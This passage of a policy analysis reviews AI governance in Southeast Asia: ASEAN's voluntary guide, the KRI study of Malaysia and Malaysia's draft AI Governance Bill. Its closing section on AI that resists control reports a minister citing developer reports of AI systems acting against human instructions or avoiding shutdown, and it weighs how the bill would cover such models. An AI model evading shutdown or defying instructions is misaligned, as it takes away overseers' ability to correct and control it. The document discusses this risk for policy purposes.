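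Tan also stressed that Southeast Asian governments have choices. She cited a study of the Chinese company Alibaba in Malaysia, which concluded that the country got real economic benefits from the relationship despite privacy concerns. In 5G mobile networks, Laos and Cambodia were the most willing to use Chinese suppliers, and the Philippines, Vietnam and Singapore the least. The region's largest suppliers included China's Huawei and ZTE, Finland's Nokia and Sweden's Ericsson, while American companies had no significant presence. The main alternative to Chinese suppliers was therefore Nordic, which complicates the picture of a contest between China and the United States.

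She expected the rivalry to help the region in the short term, because governments could play the two sides against each other. But she thought separate Chinese and American standards would eventually weaken international cooperation and hurt small countries, which lack the negotiating power of a bloc.

By 2026 the United States and China were both courting the region. The United States wants it to join Pax Silica, an attempt to build an AI supply chain without China, while China wants it to join its World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation. In NTU's *China and US push Southeast Asia over their AI blocs* (2026), Dylan Loh, a foreign policy scholar, said that the two powers had pressed the region before but were now "much more prepared to do so publicly". Choosing a bloc may be harder than choosing a supplier. A phone company can buy from both Nokia and Huawei, but a country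 can't easily join a supply chain meant to exclude China and also deepen its use of Chinese technology.

Analysts still disagree about how much the rivalry shapes Southeast Asia. John Lee of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, sees a consensus in the region that it is the overwhelming influence on the region's future. He warns that the United States could lead in technology and still lose the commercial contest there. Andrew Stokols, whose argument appears in SMU Urban Institute's *AI in Southeast Asia* (2026), puts more weight on domestic policy and infrastructure plans. The views of Tan's interviewees were closer to his, because they expected governments to choose technology based on price, usefulness and strategic interest.

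### ASEAN's voluntary approach

The activists Tan met in 2019 expected little of ASEAN, and its work on AI since then has followed its usual methods. In February 2024 the bloc released a guide on AI governance and ethics, and about a year later it added a supplement on generative AI (Fong, 2026, *What is Shaping Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Policies in Southeast Asia?*). The guide sets out seven principles for organisations that design or use AI. It is a soft standard, a voluntary norm that nobody can enforce.

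There is a reasonable case for a voluntary guide, since ASEAN's members have very different economies and political systems, and those with less capacity can catch up before they take on legal duties. Lowy Institute's *Which way ASEAN's AI governance approach* credits the approach with flexibility but says the drawback is that countries go their own ways. Putra (2024) is more critical, and writes that Southeast Asia, unlike Europe, has struggled to govern AI effectively. Meanwhile, nearly half of the region's companies have already taken AI beyond pilot projects, according to Woo and Yeoh in *The Balancing Act*.

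Tan's 2020 objections to ethics guidelines could also be made against the guide. But ASEAN has no general power to impose an AI law on its members, so the realistic alternative to a voluntary guide was probably no regional guide. Governments can borrow from the guide when they write their own laws, as the EU did with its 2019 guidelines.

By 2025 Tan was more hopeful about the bloc, at least in print. That June she wrote *Malaysia’s role in AI Safety in Southeast Asia* with Bryan Yeoh of the Malaysia Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, a national centre that promotes both new technologies and their governance. They were equal co-authors, so the article's warm account of Malaysia's AI policy isn't hers alone. They argued that the region's countries need to cooperate because the harms of AI cross borders, and that a bloc of 700 million people would do better in negotiations with large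 states and technology companies.

Their main example was the scam compounds of Myanmar and Cambodia, which have adopted AI to automate and expand their fraud. They cited losses of $18–37 billion in 2023, and an estimate that criminals had trafficked more than 200,000 people and forced them to run the scams. These figures do not separate out AI's contribution. The example is good evidence that one country's weak enforcement can hurt people elsewhere, but it is a hard case for ASEAN. Closing a compound takes police and a willing government, and the principle of non-interference limits what neighbours can demand.

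Yeoh and Tan put much of their hope in the ASEAN AI Safety Network, which Malaysia was trying to establish during its year as ASEAN's chair. The Malaysian Ministry of Digital, quoted in *Malaysia’s Role in Global AI Governance* (Gong, 2025), says the network is meant to support safety research, promote responsible development and make members' approaches more compatible. Yeoh and Tan also said it could give the region a single voice in global discussions.

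None of these purposes would let the network inspect an AI system or penalise a company. It could still be valuable if members used it to report incidents to one another, because a small country could then learn of a dangerous product before it caused harm there. Yeoh and Tan call for shared incident monitoring, but governments would then have to disclose failures, including those of systems they had bought, and ASEAN has rarely made its members do that. The network would be much more useful if members had a duty to report incidents than if they only exchanged good practice.

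Vietnam has gone further than any ASEAN-wide agreement. In December 2025 it passed the bloc's first standalone AI law, according to KPMG's *From capacity to capability* (2026). Singapore instead released a governance framework for AI agents the following month. Vietnam's law shows that an ASEAN member can legislate despite the bloc's preference for voluntary rules, and without leading the world in AI. This supports Tan's advice to put strong local rules first.

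The law may not satisfy her other concerns. Vietnam is a one-party state, and an AI law can bind companies without doing much to limit government surveillance. One national law also does little for people in Laos or Timor-Leste, and if other ASEAN members pass incompatible laws, companies may find it easiest to serve only the larger markets. Enforcement will matter at least as much as the law's wording. In June 2026, the Tech for Good Institute's *Southeast Asia's New Phase of Digital Governance* found that governments across the region were moving from designing digital policy to implementing and enforcing it.

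### Whether the region's policies differ

A 2024 study by Andrew Keith suggests that Southeast Asian governments do not want AI rules very different from the Global North's, even if the Global North overlooks other countries' priorities when it writes them. Keith compared the AI policies of Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam with those of Australia and Singapore, which belong to the Global Partnership on AI, an international body that works on responsible AI. According to Longterm Wiki's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in Southeast Asia*, Keith found the policies' ethical content broadly compatible, although the first four countries gave developing people's skills priority over ethics.

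This finding counts against the idea that the region's governments hold a distinct set of values that international principles ignore. It is also mildly encouraging for cooperation, since countries that already agree on principles have less to negotiate. But it is weak evidence about which countries have the power to set those principles. Governments that come late to a subject often copy existing documents, so their policies could match because everyone agrees or because a few countries wrote the template. Comparing policies also doesn't show whether anyone follows them. The sample limits the result too, because Singapore, the region's richest and best-prepared country, is on the other side of the comparison, and ASEAN's poorest members are left out.

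Tan's claim has the opposite limitation. She has good grounds for saying the region depends on foreign technology and has had little influence over its design, but this does not show that its governments would write different principles if they had more influence. The two findings are compatible, since a country can fully agree with an international declaration and still be unable to get a foreign company to answer a complaint. The priority on skills also fits Tan's account well, because a government that lacks trained people will struggle to apply principles no matter who wrote them.

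Tan's concern in 2020 was with the people affected by AI, but Keith's comparison covers official policies, which may not reflect those people's views. If officials in Hanoi and Canberra agree, it may be because neither group consulted the people affected, such as delivery drivers.

### The Global South in international talks

Tan has supported wider participation in global AI governance for several years. In *Beyond the North-South Fork on the Road to AI Governance*, Ajijola, Gupta and colleagues (2022) list her as a contributor to an action plan on the subject. She made her most concrete proposals a year later, in a submission with Rachel Gong to the consultation on the Global Digital Compact, a United Nations agreement on digital technology.

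Gong and Tan (2023), in *Digital Governance*, wanted powerful states and large technology companies to pay into an independent fund that would help underrepresented people take part in global AI governance, train them in the technical issues and keep them in contact with senior policymakers. They also wanted a binding global framework, so that people would not get weaker protection because of where they live. Both the organisations that build AI and those that adopt it would have to assess its effects on society. They asked for global data standards that would cover the tax and health records that states collect, as well as the data that companies gather.

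The fund is the more practical of the two main ideas. Travel, time and technical training cost money, and without help the same well-funded organisations will keep attending. The fund's independence would need protection, because its contributors would include companies and states that participants might want to criticise. The binding framework faces a bigger obstacle because the countries with the most AI have the least reason to accept it. States adopted the Compact in September 2024 as a non-binding agreement. The following February, the United States and Britain declined to sign even a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI at the Paris summit, although sixty other countries did. Gong thought Malaysia might have little influence at such a summit and could do more through regional initiatives.

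Representation has improved since then. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) reports that researchers launched a Global South Network for Trustworthy AI at the next summit, which India hosted in February 2026. Later that year, El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which drew more than 4,200 registered participants from nearly 170 member states, according to the Geneva Graduate Institute. But Pax Silica and China's new organisation operate outside the UN, and a small country's participation in the Dialogue matters less if the major powers settle important questions elsewhere.

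Southeast Asians have also been making their own case. In August 2025 the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and the non-profit AI Safety Asia published *AI Safety Governance, The Southeast Asian Way*, a report on the region's AI policies. Its recommendations came partly from six roundtables with officials, companies, academics and civil society. Tan is not a co-author, and the recommendations can't be assumed to be hers, but the report names her in a long list of people that also includes a Cambodian official, a lawyer and staff of both organisations.

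Attendance is also a poor measure of influence. In the Global Network Initiative's *Can the majority world keep up in the AI race?*, a participant from Nepal wrote that the UN Dialogue had limited discussion of AI's environmental effects or of issues affecting Indigenous communities, sexual and gender minorities and people with disabilities. Gong and Tan had anticipated this problem in 2023, when they asked that underrepresented groups help set the agenda and allocate resources, not just be invited.

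## The Khazanah study of Malaysia and the AI Governance Bill

Enforceable AI rules in Southeast Asia have to come from national governments. Tan's most detailed work on a single country is a study of Malaysia, which she began in 2024 with three KRI colleagues, Gong, Khoo Wei Yang and Nik Syafiah Anis Nik Sharifulden. They interviewed people who work on AI policy there and discussed their preliminary findings at a roundtable in Kuala Lumpur on 27 August 2024. They published the results in January 2025 as *AI Governance in Malaysia* (Tan, Gong and colleagues, 2025).

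### The roundtable and its polls

*Navigating Malaysia's AI Future* (Tan, 2024) describes two polls that KRI held at the roundtable. In the first, 25 of 31 voters said Malaysia should govern AI mainly through standards rather than mainly through laws. In the second, 23 of 30 voters preferred separate rules for each sector, such as finance or health (vertical regulation), to one general AI law for all sectors, like the EU's AI Act (horizontal regulation).

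The polls prove little about opinion in Malaysia, mainly because the participants were invited, and no calculation can correct for that selection. A group with more delivery riders, or more people whom an algorithm had refused a loan, might have voted differently. The small sample matters less. If KRI had drawn 31 people at random from everyone who works on AI policy in the country, 25 votes would be good evidence of a majority, with the true share probably between 64% and 91%. The first question also offered a slightly false choice, because a law can require companies to follow a standard.

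Tan wrote that the sample was not representative and the choices were "not binary". She and Nik Sharifulden were less careful in their February 2025 Malay Mail article, where they wrote that most AI policy stakeholders in Malaysia supported a lighter approach. They also had the interviews to draw on, but their claim extended to stakeholders they had not asked.

The participants broadly agreed that government agencies were running AI projects in silos, duplicating work and wasting limited resources. Most liked KRI's idea of a central AI agency, but they disagreed considerably about whether it should oversee regulation. KRI proposed the agency publicly that September, as The Sun reported in *KRI suggests govt establish central national AI agency*. The government set up the National AI Office (NAIO) on 12 December 2024, according to Xinhua's *Technology, AI advances must be balanced with human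 values, national identity* (2026). Officials had probably been working on the office for some time, so it may not have come from KRI's proposal. Tan's article cites a news report from 12 September in which the Digital Ministry was already promising details of the office.

### Three risks, and the readiness to deal with them

Tan and her co-authors identify three kinds of AI risk for Malaysia, which they describe in extracts printed in The Edge Malaysia's *Clarity on AI’s impact crucial for governance framework* (2025):

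- **Being left behind.** If companies and public agencies are slow to adopt AI, Malaysians miss its benefits and traditional firms lose business to more digital competitors.
- **Unintended harm.** Some of this is accidental, as when a driverless vehicle fails or a model trained on poor data treats people unfairly. Some is structural, meaning that AI changes work, the environment or the distribution of wealth, even if every system does what its makers intended.
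- **Malicious use.** This includes cyberattacks, fraud and autonomous weapons, along with some disinformation that may be legal. AI makes such attacks cheap enough for many more people to attempt.

Structural harm is the closest of these to the societal harm Tan wrote about in 2023. Being left behind differs from the others because it is a risk of not using AI. Including it makes sense for a developing country, where patients can suffer when a hospital lacks a useful tool as well as when it has a bad one.

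In the Malay Mail article, Tan and Nik Sharifulden present the three risks as a trade-off in which too much regulation may leave Malaysia behind and too little exposes it to unintended harm and misuse. This is too simple, because developing countries may be slow to adopt AI for reasons that looser rules wouldn't fix. *What AI Risks Concern Malaysia?* (Gong and Khoo, 2025) suggests that they may lack use cases, worry about the cost or find that the models don't suit them. Tan and Nik Sharifulden partly recognise this, adding that laws can help adoption, for instance by making clear which uses of other people's intellectual property are lawful.

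The study's more original part is its distinction between risk and AI readiness, the governance, capabilities, education and resources a country needs to adopt AI safely. The authors noticed that some of the worries they heard were really about Malaysia's ability to cope. Malaysia has a National Data Sharing Policy, for example, but its governance structures still discourage public bodies and companies from sharing information. Few people know their privacy rights, and most small businesses probably don't know what rules apply to their AI products. The authors write that such gaps "are not AI risks per se" but make the risks worse.

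One of Gong and Khoo's examples shows why it is useful to distinguish risk from readiness. American lawyers submitted legal briefs written by ChatGPT to court without checking them, and the briefs cited cases it had invented. The invented cases are a fault in the tool, which its developer has to fix. The failure to check is a lack of readiness, which a law school or bar association could address. However, Gong and Khoo list the whole episode under unintended harm, so even they don't draw the line very sharply.

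The distinction also causes a timing problem. Tan and Nik Sharifulden want a balance between guidance and enforcement that suits the country's readiness. But governance is one of the four parts of readiness, so a country that delays laws until it is ready also delays part of its readiness.

### The recommendations

Tan and colleagues name five challenges: poor coordination among the people and agencies involved, limited state capacity, complicated regulatory frameworks, the need to balance innovation and regulation, and external factors that Malaysia can't control. They make six recommendations:

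1. Coordinate the AI initiatives that already exist, and treat this as long-term work.
2. Settle Malaysia's position on the main global debates and take part in writing international rules.
3. Set up an agile regulatory framework that uses other tools alongside legislation.
4. Strengthen data governance, with common principles for sharing data.
5. Help experts and the public understand AI's effects, and include non-experts in discussions about governing it.
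6. Support research and independent oversight, which would include collecting data on harms and on high-risk uses of AI.

The last recommendation is probably the hardest for a government to accept, because the oversight would cover the government's own high-risk uses as well as those of large corporations. The oversight would also show whether the other recommendations were working. The authors add that their goals may not be met without adequate funding.

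### Softer rules now, tighter ones later

In their Malay Mail article, Tan and Nik Sharifulden recommend a softer approach for now and say that Malaysia may need tighter rules and laws in the longer term. Until then, officials could find and fill gaps in existing laws, with each sector moving at its own pace. They report that stakeholders want any general AI act to be modular, with a basic framework law alongside sector rules and standards. Regulators could then update the rules without a lengthy parliamentary process.

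The modular design is reasonable on practical grounds, because a regulator with few trained staff can't enforce a demanding law and AI changes faster than parliaments legislate. But it is less democratic, because ministers and regulators decide more without a vote when parliament writes less into the act.

The softer approach is mostly consistent with Tan's 2020 doubts about ethics guidelines, since she had accepted technical standards as one way to give them force. Unlike a bare commitment to fairness, a technical standard can specify a test for an auditor to run. Her earlier doubts apply more directly to monitoring. Tan and Nik Sharifulden write that oversight will probably depend on legal requirements for transparency or other mandatory reporting. If so, a government that relies on voluntary measures will lack the information to tell whether they are working.

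Their article also gives no threshold at which Malaysia should tighten its rules. Without the incident records that Tan later called for in Sarawak, a lot of harm could build up before anyone had evidence to justify stricter rules. A legal duty to report incidents would have been a sensible early exception to the softer approach.

Some in Malaysian civil society wanted faster action. Sinar Project's *Leading Regional AI Governance* (2025) argued that the national framework offered broad ethical principles but urgently needed "operational assurances". It also called for regulatory reform on algorithmic accountability.

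### The government's proposals

The government moved towards binding rules fairly quickly. In September 2024 it had issued voluntary national guidelines on AI ethics. In March 2026 it launched a national platform for AI standards and confirmed that it was drafting a general AI law, according to KPMG. On 10 July NAIO published a consultation paper on the AI Governance Bill and gave the public three weeks to respond. The law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners (2026) describes this as a shift from voluntary guidelines to legally enforceable accountability. Its summary and one by another law firm, Baker McKenzie, set out the main proposals:

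- **A central AI authority** would maintain a risk framework, investigate incidents, issue directions to reduce risk and help organisations use AI. It could delegate powers to existing regulators as "sectoral leads", which would adapt the national rules to fields such as finance.
- **Developers and deployers** (the organisations that build or shape AI systems, and those that put them to use) would have to show "due regard" for five principles: human dignity, transparency, accountability, safety and data governance.
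- **Three risk tiers** would determine how strict the rules are. The law would ban any system that someone builds or uses with intent to cause harm. High-risk systems, which create a risk of harm without any such intent, would need risk assessments, documentation, human oversight and monitoring. Low-risk systems would face lighter requirements.
- **Incident reports** would cover near misses as well as actual harm, and the public could complain to the authority.
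- **A sandbox** would let companies test AI under supervision without immediately facing all the rules.

Much of this, including the central coordination, the role for sector regulators and the record of incidents, resembles the KRI study. A framework law with sector codes is also close to the modular act that KRI's stakeholders suggested. These similarities don't show that the study influenced the bill, since the EU had already passed a law with risk tiers and others in Malaysia had similar ideas. According to the Tech for Good Institute, participants at a closed-door roundtable in June 2026 wanted the law to fill gaps, build on existing regulators and clarify incident reporting. Tan attended, but the institute's summary does not attribute these views to individuals.

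KRI and NAIO differ most clearly on timing. KRI's researchers wanted tighter law later, if Malaysia needed it, while NAIO proposed enforceable duties about eighteen months after KRI's report. NAIO also thinks that relying on sector rules alone risks fragmented and inconsistent standards, so it wants a horizontal law with vertical, or sector-specific, detail. This would partly meet the preference of the 23 people who voted for vertical rules in 2024.

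The proposals also fall short of the independent oversight that KRI recommended. The central authority would both help public agencies adopt AI and investigate when AI goes wrong, which gives it a reason to go easy on projects it has supported. Systems used solely for national defence or security would be exempt. This exemption matters a lot given Tan's earlier work on police surveillance, and its scope will depend on how broadly officials interpret "security".

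Ainuddin Wahid Abdul Wahab of Universiti Malaya accepts that the exemptions are necessary but wants clearer guardrails, according to The Star's *Evolving AI could outpace regulation, warn experts* (2026). He also objects that the bill does not account for how much AI systems change after release. This objection is less convincing, because the proposed law would cover a system until it is withdrawn and would treat anyone who modifies it after deployment as a developer.

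The proposals are fairly strong on imported AI, the central problem in Tan's 2021 report. They cover any system used by a deployer established in Malaysia, wherever the servers are. A bank in Kuala Lumpur would therefore be responsible for how it uses an American model, even if the authority had little power over the American developer.

### A lawful pay cut

Structural harm is a bigger gap. The consultation paper lists four kinds of harm: death, bodily injury, unlawful deprivation of a fundamental liberty under the Federal Constitution, and breach of any written law. A hypothetical case, not taken from the KRI study or the consultation paper, shows what this list can miss.

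Suppose a delivery platform adjusts its algorithm so that riders across a city earn RM0.50 less per order, and that this breaks no law. If 10,000 riders each make 20 deliveries a day, they lose RM100,000 a day between them. Tested against the four harms:

- **Death and bodily injury.** The pay cut itself injures nobody. Riders might work longer or ride faster to make up the money, and some might crash, but the authority would have to link those crashes to the algorithm rather than to traffic or rain.
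- **Loss of liberty.** The riders are poorer, but nobody has unlawfully deprived them of a liberty.
- **Breach of written law.** There is none, by assumption.

The authority would probably treat the algorithm as low-risk unless it accepted the argument about crashes. The riders would also struggle to use the complaints channel, because an incident has to involve actual or possible AI harm. Yet Gong and Khoo include lower wages among the structural harms of AI, and Tan and Gong had described how platforms can change drivers' pay without consulting them.

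The final bill could still cover this case. In *Malaysia’s proposed AI Governance Bill* (2026), the consultancy Access Partnership expects systems used in employment to be closer to high-risk than low-risk. The platform would then have to assess its algorithm, though it could truthfully report little risk of the four harms. The transparency principle might help riders more, since it applies to systems with "material effects", and a pay cut is surely material. Rahmat Lim & Partners also describe the four harms as a non-exhaustive baseline, and NAIO asked the public which risk categories it should add. A category for serious economic harm to a group would cover the riders' case.

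A reasonable argument against adding one is that a manager with a spreadsheet could make the same pay cut, and it would be odd for the law to treat the cut as a harm only when an algorithm makes it. In January 2026 the government told parliament that existing laws would deal with AI's negative impacts, Malay Mail reported. But that works only where those laws offer a remedy, and they offer these riders none. A modest compromise would be to make large platforms report changes in average pay, so that labour officials would at least know about them.

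### Delays and a safety institute

The bill is behind schedule. In April 2026 the plan was to take it to Cabinet by the middle of the year, and in July Access Partnership expected it to reach parliament in November or December. In September, The Star's *AI Governance Bill expected by early 2027, says Gobind* (2026) reported that the digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, had given the first quarter of 2027 as the latest date. By 5 October he expected to table it early in the new year, according to The Star's *Gobind* (2026).

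Meanwhile, in July 2026, the government turned NAIO into a more permanent body called AI Malaysia. On 24 November Gobind told parliament that a Malaysia AI Safety Institute was under development within AI Malaysia, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026). The institute would research and test for safety risks, and develop evaluation methods and standards for the sectors that need them. This could ease the shortage of state capacity that KRI identified, because Malaysia can learn to test the AI it imports. The institute would be more credible if it had to publish its results, since its parent body also promotes AI.

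Gobind also said the government was working on crisis protocols for risks such as children becoming emotionally dependent on AI companions. Emotional dependence isn't one of the four harms either, so the ministry may already be considering harms beyond its July list.

### AI that resists control

KRI's researchers and the minister have differed over how far ahead Malaysia should plan for AI risks. In February 2025 Gong and Khoo urged the country to improve its readiness "without speculating about uncertain risks such as AI superintelligence". Tan did not write that article, though she gave similar advice in Sarawak. On 28 October 2026 Gobind told parliament that the bill was a reasonable response to AI systems that might act against human instructions or avoid shutdown. He cited reports by the American AI company Anthropic, according to Astro Awani's *RUU Tadbir Urus AI tangani risiko autonomi,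 penyalahgunaan identiti*.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a system can resist a shutdown command without being superintelligent. Gong and Khoo's advice was a sensible way for a government with few specialists to set priorities in early 2025, but it now looks too narrow. It is a poor reason to ignore behaviour that a leading developer has since reported.

The July proposals only partly address this risk. The ban applies only if someone intends to cause harm, and a developer whose model evades shutdown usually doesn't. The authority could treat the model as high-risk, require reports of near misses and direct a Malaysian company to reduce the danger. The developer, probably in the United States or China, would have to fix the model, so Malaysia's incident reports would be most useful if Malaysia shared them abroad, perhaps through the ASEAN AI Safety Network.

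Tan does not appear to have commented publicly on the July proposals or on AI that resists shutdown. Her closest comments came in a radio interview in April 2026, before the consultation. In *Is Malaysia ready for AI?* (2026), Khazanah Research Institute paraphrases her as saying that effective AI governance takes time and coordination. In their 2025 article on AI safety, Yeoh and Tan regretted that countries were sidelining safety in a race for technological supremacy, but did not discuss AI that resists control.
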